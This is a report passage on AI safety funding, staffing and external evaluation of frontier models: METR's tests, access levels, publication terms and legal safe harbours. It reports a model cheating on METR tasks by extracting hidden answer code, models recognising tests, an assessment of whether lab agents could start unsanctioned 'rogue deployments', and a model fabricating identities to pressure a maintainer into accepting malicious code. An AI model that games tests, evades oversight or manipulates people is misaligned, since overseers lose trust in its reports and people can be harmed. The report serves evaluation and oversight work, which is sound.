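Staff movements suggest that shares matter. Nolan reported data from the firm Zeki, which tracked 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten AI companies. In 2025 Anthropic hired 22 people for each one who left, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. Google DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the spring of 2023 to about 2 in the summer of 2026. A quarter of those who had recently left DeepMind went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

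DeepMind staff gave several reasons for the departures, including rivals' cash offers, shares in companies that had not yet gone public, and low morale. Zeki thought the new limits on publication might also have made DeepMind less attractive to researchers. If so, a lab that publishes less to stay ahead may lose some of its researchers. The data cover all technical staff, so they can't show whether safety researchers moved for the same reasons.

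The labs' advantage over everyone else is even greater in computing power. In July 2026 Coefficient gave Epoch AI $600,000 for computing. Anthropic has committed $750 billion, more than a million times as much. That commitment covers several years and is mostly for training models and serving customers, so Anthropic's safety team gets only a fraction of the capacity. But even a small fraction would let a researcher run experiments that no nonprofit could afford. Someone who wants to study how the largest models learn to deceive may therefore join a lab for scientific reasons and consider the shares a secondary benefit.

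### Whether the field is short of people or money

Most attendees at the 2026 Summit on Existential Security thought the field lacked talented people more than money. The growth in funding supports this view, since the amount the main funders expected to give more than tripled in a year, and few organisations could triple their experienced staff that quickly. In September Coefficient began a search for people to found new safety organisations, offering from $200,000 to more than $200 million each, which suggests that too few capable founders were already seeking such funding.

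Many small projects fail to get funding. In 2026, a new programme called grantmaking.ai offered $1 million and received 581 applications. Reviewers endorsed 91 of them, but the programme funded only 33 projects, with an average of about $30,000 each. At least 58 endorsed projects got nothing from that round. A fund for research on corrigibility (making AI systems accept correction) supported eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round.

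Both sides could be right about different people. A donor with $20 million may not find anyone able to run a large research organisation, while a recent graduate can't get $30,000 to test an idea. With that grant, the graduate might have become the leader the donor needs in five years.

There may also be too few people to choose the grants. Coefficient has about 75 full-time-equivalent staff working on AI safety, or about $13 million of expected grants for each. The OpenAI Foundation has publicly named only three people on its safety team, or more than $80 million for each. Most of the largest funders look for projects themselves and do not take general applications, so a good researcher they have never met could go unfunded even when plenty of money is available.

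One Summit respondent complained that most fellowships, which are meant to increase the supply of researchers, served as internships for the labs. Few figures are available to check this. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* page, an unofficial source, says that more than 40% of participants in Anthropic's fellowship got full-time jobs, and that 78% of those who completed MATS, a large independent programme, work in alignment. The 40% is unsurprising, since Anthropic presumably runs its fellowship partly to find staff. The 78% includes people at universities and nonprofits as well as labs, so it doesn't show how many went to labs.

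Even if most fellows joined labs, the programmes might still help the rest of the field. If 60 of a programme's 100 fellows went to labs, independent organisations would have 40 new candidates who might otherwise have chosen another career. But the programme would do less for independent research than its donors expected, and they would have paid for part of the labs' recruitment. Some people also leave labs for independent organisations. Cunningham moved to METR from OpenAI, and Benton moved there from Anthropic.

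## What outside researchers are allowed to test and publish

Researchers outside the labs can examine a frontier model only as closely as its developer permits. Companies now show a few external evaluators much more than before, but they usually keep some control over what the evaluators publish. In November 2026 the nonprofit METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, but Anthropic had first removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. People who test models without an invitation haven't agreed to let the company limit what they publish, but they see much less and may lose their accounts.

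### What each kind of access can show

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, a tester can only ask questions and read the answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's workings, such as the probability it gave to each possible next word. White-box access covers the whole model, including its weights, and lets the tester retrain it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds a separate category for material outside the model, such as training data and the company's own test results.

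| What the tester can use | A question it can answer | A question it can't answer |
|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot or API (a connection for other software) | Can a stranger get past the filters and obtain help with a virus? | How much does the model know about viruses? |
| Version without safeguards | How much could it help someone who had removed the filters? | Would it hide a dangerous ability during a test? |
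| Visible reasoning | Did it fail a hacking test on purpose? | Has it left its real plans out of its written reasoning? |
| Weights | Does retraining bring out abilities that ordinary questions miss? | Would the company's staff notice if it misbehaved? |
| Models used only inside the company | Could the lab's own AI agents escape supervision today? | Will the next generation be able to? |
| Training records and staff interviews | Is AI speeding up the company's research? | Would executives stop if it became too fast? |

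Suppose a tester asks two chatbots 200 questions about making a virus, and both refuse every time. With the safeguards removed, one answers 10 questions correctly and the other answers 190. The second would be far more dangerous if a criminal found a way around its safeguards, but the tester could not see this difference by testing only the public versions.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and companies often show customers only a summary. METR (2026) had access to the full reasoning when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, along with a "railfree" version of the model. METR tried to estimate how long a software task could take a skilled person before Sol's success rate fell to 50%. But Sol cheated more than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating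 counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure reliable.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. METR might worry more if later models seemed much better behaved, since those models could have learned to avoid detection. It wrote that tests before release can't settle whether a model has done so, because an evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

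Outside researchers can study the weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro because the company published them. They need permission from Anthropic and OpenAI to study the weights of those companies' stronger models, so they have the deepest access to models that are not the most capable.

Tests of public models also miss the models that labs use only internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR asked whether the companies' AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small one, but couldn't make it hard to shut down. It expected this to change within months.

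Power concentration is harder to test for at any level, because the danger may come from an obedient model and the people who control it. An evaluator would need to know who can give the model secret instructions and whether anybody checks them. They might learn this from company logs, but probably not from the weights.

### How much time evaluators get and who can change their reports

Charnock and colleagues report that some evaluators get no access to a model before its release, some get less than a week, and others get more than 20 working days. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A team with five working days can run a two-day round of tests twice. If the team finds a bug in the test on the fourth day, it may have to publish results it doesn't trust.

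Testing time matters even more when models can recognise tests. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Apollo found no flagrant misalignment in brief testing, but the model often said it might be in a test. Apollo thought it could not learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

Evaluators usually sign confidentiality agreements too. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of secrecy. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know which company's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename.

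The terms on publication vary widely, even for the same evaluator. The table compares four of METR's projects from 2026.

| Project | What METR could see | The company's power over the text | What METR reported about changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol | The model, its full reasoning and some answers from OpenAI | OpenAI had to approve the post | No changes to conclusions or tone |
| Frontier Risk Report | Internal models and private information from four companies | Each could remove its own private information or leave the project, but couldn't block the report | Companies removed some details, and METR dropped some unflattering claims |
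| Review of Anthropic's report on misalignment | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Anthropic could veto or cut it | No cuts, only minor edits |
| Study of research speed at Anthropic | Internal data and staff interviews | Anthropic could remove private information | Most of the key evidence removed |

METR and OpenAI informally understood that the approval process was only meant to catch confidential information. METR warned readers not to treat the test as formal oversight, because OpenAI still had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on such information. An earlier METR test of an OpenAI model had the same terms. After METR's evaluation of GPT-5, staff member Lucas Sato listed what the published version left out, including longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said the cuts hadn't affected the conclusions.

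The Frontier Risk Report gave METR more editorial freedom, but any company could quietly leave before agreeing to share private information. If five companies had joined a project like this and the one with the worst security had left, readers would have seen four reassuring results without knowing that a fifth company had taken part. METR also admitted leaving out some unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that weren't particularly relevant. That is a reasonable editorial rule, but METR applied it while trying to keep good relations with the companies.

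*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was a smaller exercise, based only on the company's internal document. The reviewers therefore had less secret material to reveal, which makes Anthropic's restraint less impressive than it looks.

### How METR studied the speed of research at Anthropic

Automated AI research is the danger that outsiders are least able to assess, because most of the evidence is inside the labs. A METR team equal to about two and a half full-time people studied it at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about 15 interviews and examined data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic didn't pay METR, but let the team use its models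 for free, mostly to analyse data.

METR used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many AI tests into one score. The score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

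It also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace had doubled from 10 points a year to 20, AI would account for roughly 8 of the extra 10 points. METR called this judgement substantially uncertain.

Readers can check only part of this reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" because it could help other developers move faster. This included estimates of how quickly Anthropic's methods were improving and details of what might slow that improvement. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, which they wouldn't if METR had needed Anthropic's permission to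 mention the cuts.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) wanted fewer cuts but accepted them as a condition of getting the report at all. He thought METR was implying that the hidden evidence made a stronger case than the published part. METR's own account is less clear on this, because METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

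Anthropic also dropped one planned check, of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, before METR had reached a conclusion. The check could have provided some of the best evidence yet on how commercial pressure affects safety work. Trade secrecy seems a weak reason for dropping it, because a rival would learn little about how to train a model from a simple percentage. But there may have been practical obstacles, such as deciding whether an experiment that makes a model more reliable counts as safety research.

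METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In private, the company's central estimate was just under two, and it thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate but concealed how close that estimate was to two and how uncertain it was.

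This small difference matters because most of Anthropic's promises to delay depend on the automated-research threshold in its safety policy, and a doubling in the speed of progress is one way to cross it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra, quoted by Mowshowitz, went further and thought Anthropic had crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

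### Whether evaluators are independent

METR's main difficulty is that much of its work depends on AI companies giving it access. One reader commented under the Frontier Risk Report that the evaluator "needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". METR takes no funding from AI companies, though, and refuses donations from employees of frontier labs. It raised commitments of about $71 million from other sources in the six months to August 2026.

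Companies pay their financial auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to please them. But the law requires many companies to have an audit, so a company that dislikes its auditor has to find another one. An AI lab that disliked METR could simply stop cooperating, and METR acknowledged that criticising Anthropic's cuts might affect its future access to companies.

Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to restrain Anthropic. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. During the study of research speed, one team member discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR assigned a colleague without this conflict to review that person's work.

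These ties are hard to avoid completely, because people who know how to train a frontier model have usually worked at a lab or know people who have. But a past job at a lab doesn't necessarily make an evaluator sympathetic to it. Joe Benton and Tom Cunningham both joined METR after developing doubts about the labs they worked for.

METR has also criticised Anthropic without losing access. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on automated research and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of people who used its model, but METR thought the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample and its framing of the questions. Three months later, Anthropic let METR begin the much deeper study. This is encouraging, but Anthropic has built its reputation on safety, and a company that hasn't might respond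 differently.

In October Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR staff "employee-like access". Six people received company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that the company can't veto their conclusions but can require cuts to some sensitive findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should have no shares in the company they assess and shouldn't depend on it financially. It also names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, Google DeepMind often mentions outside assessments without naming the evaluators, so readers can't check for conflicts of interest.

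Accountants can check a company's books against agreed rules, but even with better contracts, AI evaluators would have no agreed way to measure whether a system might try to escape human control. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, therefore considers it premature to talk of "auditing" AI companies. If two evaluators see the same secret data and one puts the risk at 1% and the other at 20%, outsiders cannot tell which is right. Publishing the evidence would let other researchers find mistakes and develop better methods.

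### Testing a model without an invitation

Anyone can open an account and look for flaws, but companies' terms of service often forbid the behaviour testers need to study. To find out whether a chatbot will help make a virus, a researcher has to ask it to. The company's monitoring software may then close her account, which would be the right response if she were a terrorist.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues argued that the risk of losing an account may discourage many researchers. Companies often claimed to support independent research without saying which tests they allowed. OpenAI often didn't enforce its rules, but researchers couldn't know in advance whether it would. The paper also described companies using their terms to discourage research into copyright. It cited the artist Reid Southen, whom Midjourney banned after he and Gary Marcus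 found that its image generator reproduced scenes from well-known films.

Researchers also worry about lawsuits. US law forbids some kinds of unauthorised access to computers and some ways of getting around technical protections, and it isn't always clear whether this covers tricking a chatbot. A university may advise a student to drop a project even if the company would probably never sue.

Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would agree not to sue people who do research in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts. For example, a university could vouch for a researcher in advance, or an independent body could hear her appeal if the company suspended her. The second promise matters because a researcher who loses access can't finish her study, even if she is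 safe from being sued.

A year later, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and another group of colleagues, suggested borrowing more from computer security. Researchers would report flaws in a standard format, companies would run reporting programmes that cover more than security bugs, and a central organisation would pass each report to everyone affected. If a trick for extracting weapons instructions works on six companies' models and the researcher tells only one company, criminals can keep using it on the other five.

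Some companies have accepted parts of this. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and academic safety research after seeing an early draft of the 2024 proposal, though Longpre and colleagues still found its scope unclear. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, make a broader promise not to take legal or technical action against independent external evaluators for testing their models or publishing the results. In return, evaluators must follow rules such as reporting flaws responsibly and not deliberately misusing private data. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

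The Code still offers less protection than the 2024 proposal because it mainly covers evaluators a company has accepted under its own published criteria. A graduate student who tests a chatbot from her personal account without applying may have no protection, even though she may be the person most likely to study something the company would rather ignore.

### Companies' reasons for limiting access

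Charnock and colleagues accept that deeper access carries security risks. An evaluator given a version of a model that never refuses requests could misuse it, and the probabilities a model gives for each word can help a rival work out that model's size and design. An evaluator who works for several labs could also accidentally carry ideas between them. This last risk applies to METR, which has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

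Evaluators also suffer security failures. In 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to access public models and later probed METR's public systems, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Bot Mutiny noted that in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure the maintainer of a real software project into accepting malicious code. The model had internet access, and its safeguards against cyberattacks were off, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but the incident shows that a dangerous model can cause trouble even when a careful evaluator is testing it.

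These are good reasons to control access, but most of them don't justify refusing it. A company can keep the model on its own computers, let evaluators run approved tests through a secure connection, and record everything they do. It can also check their backgrounds and close their accounts when they finish. Other industries already use similar precautions, and Charnock and colleagues think these measures could probably deal with most of the danger.

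Trade secrets are a harder case because the commercial and safety reasons for withholding them can overlap. If Anthropic has found a way to train models twice as efficiently, publishing it would help competitors and speed up the race that many safety researchers fear. The company would give the same explanation for withholding it whether it cared mainly about profit or safety.

If Anthropic's only worry about publishing the evidence were that it would help rivals, it could still show the evidence confidentially to a second evaluator or a government body. Mowshowitz suggested that Congress should ask for the full report and subpoena the company, an idea he took from the journalist Kelsey Piper. A second review wouldn't let the public check METR's work, but it would reduce the chance that one team's mistake went unnoticed.

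Companies also say little about how much time outside testing takes. Charnock and colleagues note that longer evaluations take employees' attention and could interfere with release schedules. Commercial pressure probably affects outside testing most through these schedules. A company with a competitor close behind could give an evaluator the model's weights, its full reasoning and internal records, and still learn nothing useful from the test if the launch were three days away.

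### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. It also lets the EU's AI Office request access to a model and evaluate it, either itself or through independent experts it appoints. Companies can sign the Code of Practice to help show that they comply. Those that sign agree to use qualified external evaluators as well as their own staff, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they can't find a suitable evaluator.

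The Code requires that evaluators have "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term precisely. It allows for "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" methods. Charnock and colleagues suggest matching these to their own three access levels. Black-box access and minimal information might be enough for a small update, while a model with a sudden jump in ability would need white-box access and comprehensive information. Until regulators decide what counts as appropriate, a company could argue that a few days of typing questions into a chatbot was enough for almost any model.

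California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and, when they release a new frontier model, to report how far outside evaluators were involved. It doesn't require outside testing, so a company that used no outside evaluators could comply by saying so. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required annual independent audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, largely follows SB 53. Developers must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, but they don't have to allow outside audits.

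In 2026, Anthropic and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. A pledge does not give evaluators the right to enter a company's lab if the company changes its mind.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. They would check whether Anthropic follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains models and the finished products. In November, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that legislation include such evaluators.

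A law could fix the weakness Gyges identified, which is that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority whenever it wants. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside some banks, but a bank can't dismiss supervisors whose findings it dislikes. A law could also cover labs that have never invited evaluators in. And if every competitor had to accept evaluators, a company would lose less by giving them the time they needed.

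How useful this would be depends on the details. If labs could choose their own evaluators, they might pick the least demanding ones. If labs could still remove any private information from the evaluators' reports, the public might again receive a conclusion without most of the evidence. The evaluators would have much more power if a government agency could see the full reports and delay a release, but researchers who fear power concentration would then want to know who oversaw the agency. By 1 December, Amodei's proposals had met with "a chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).
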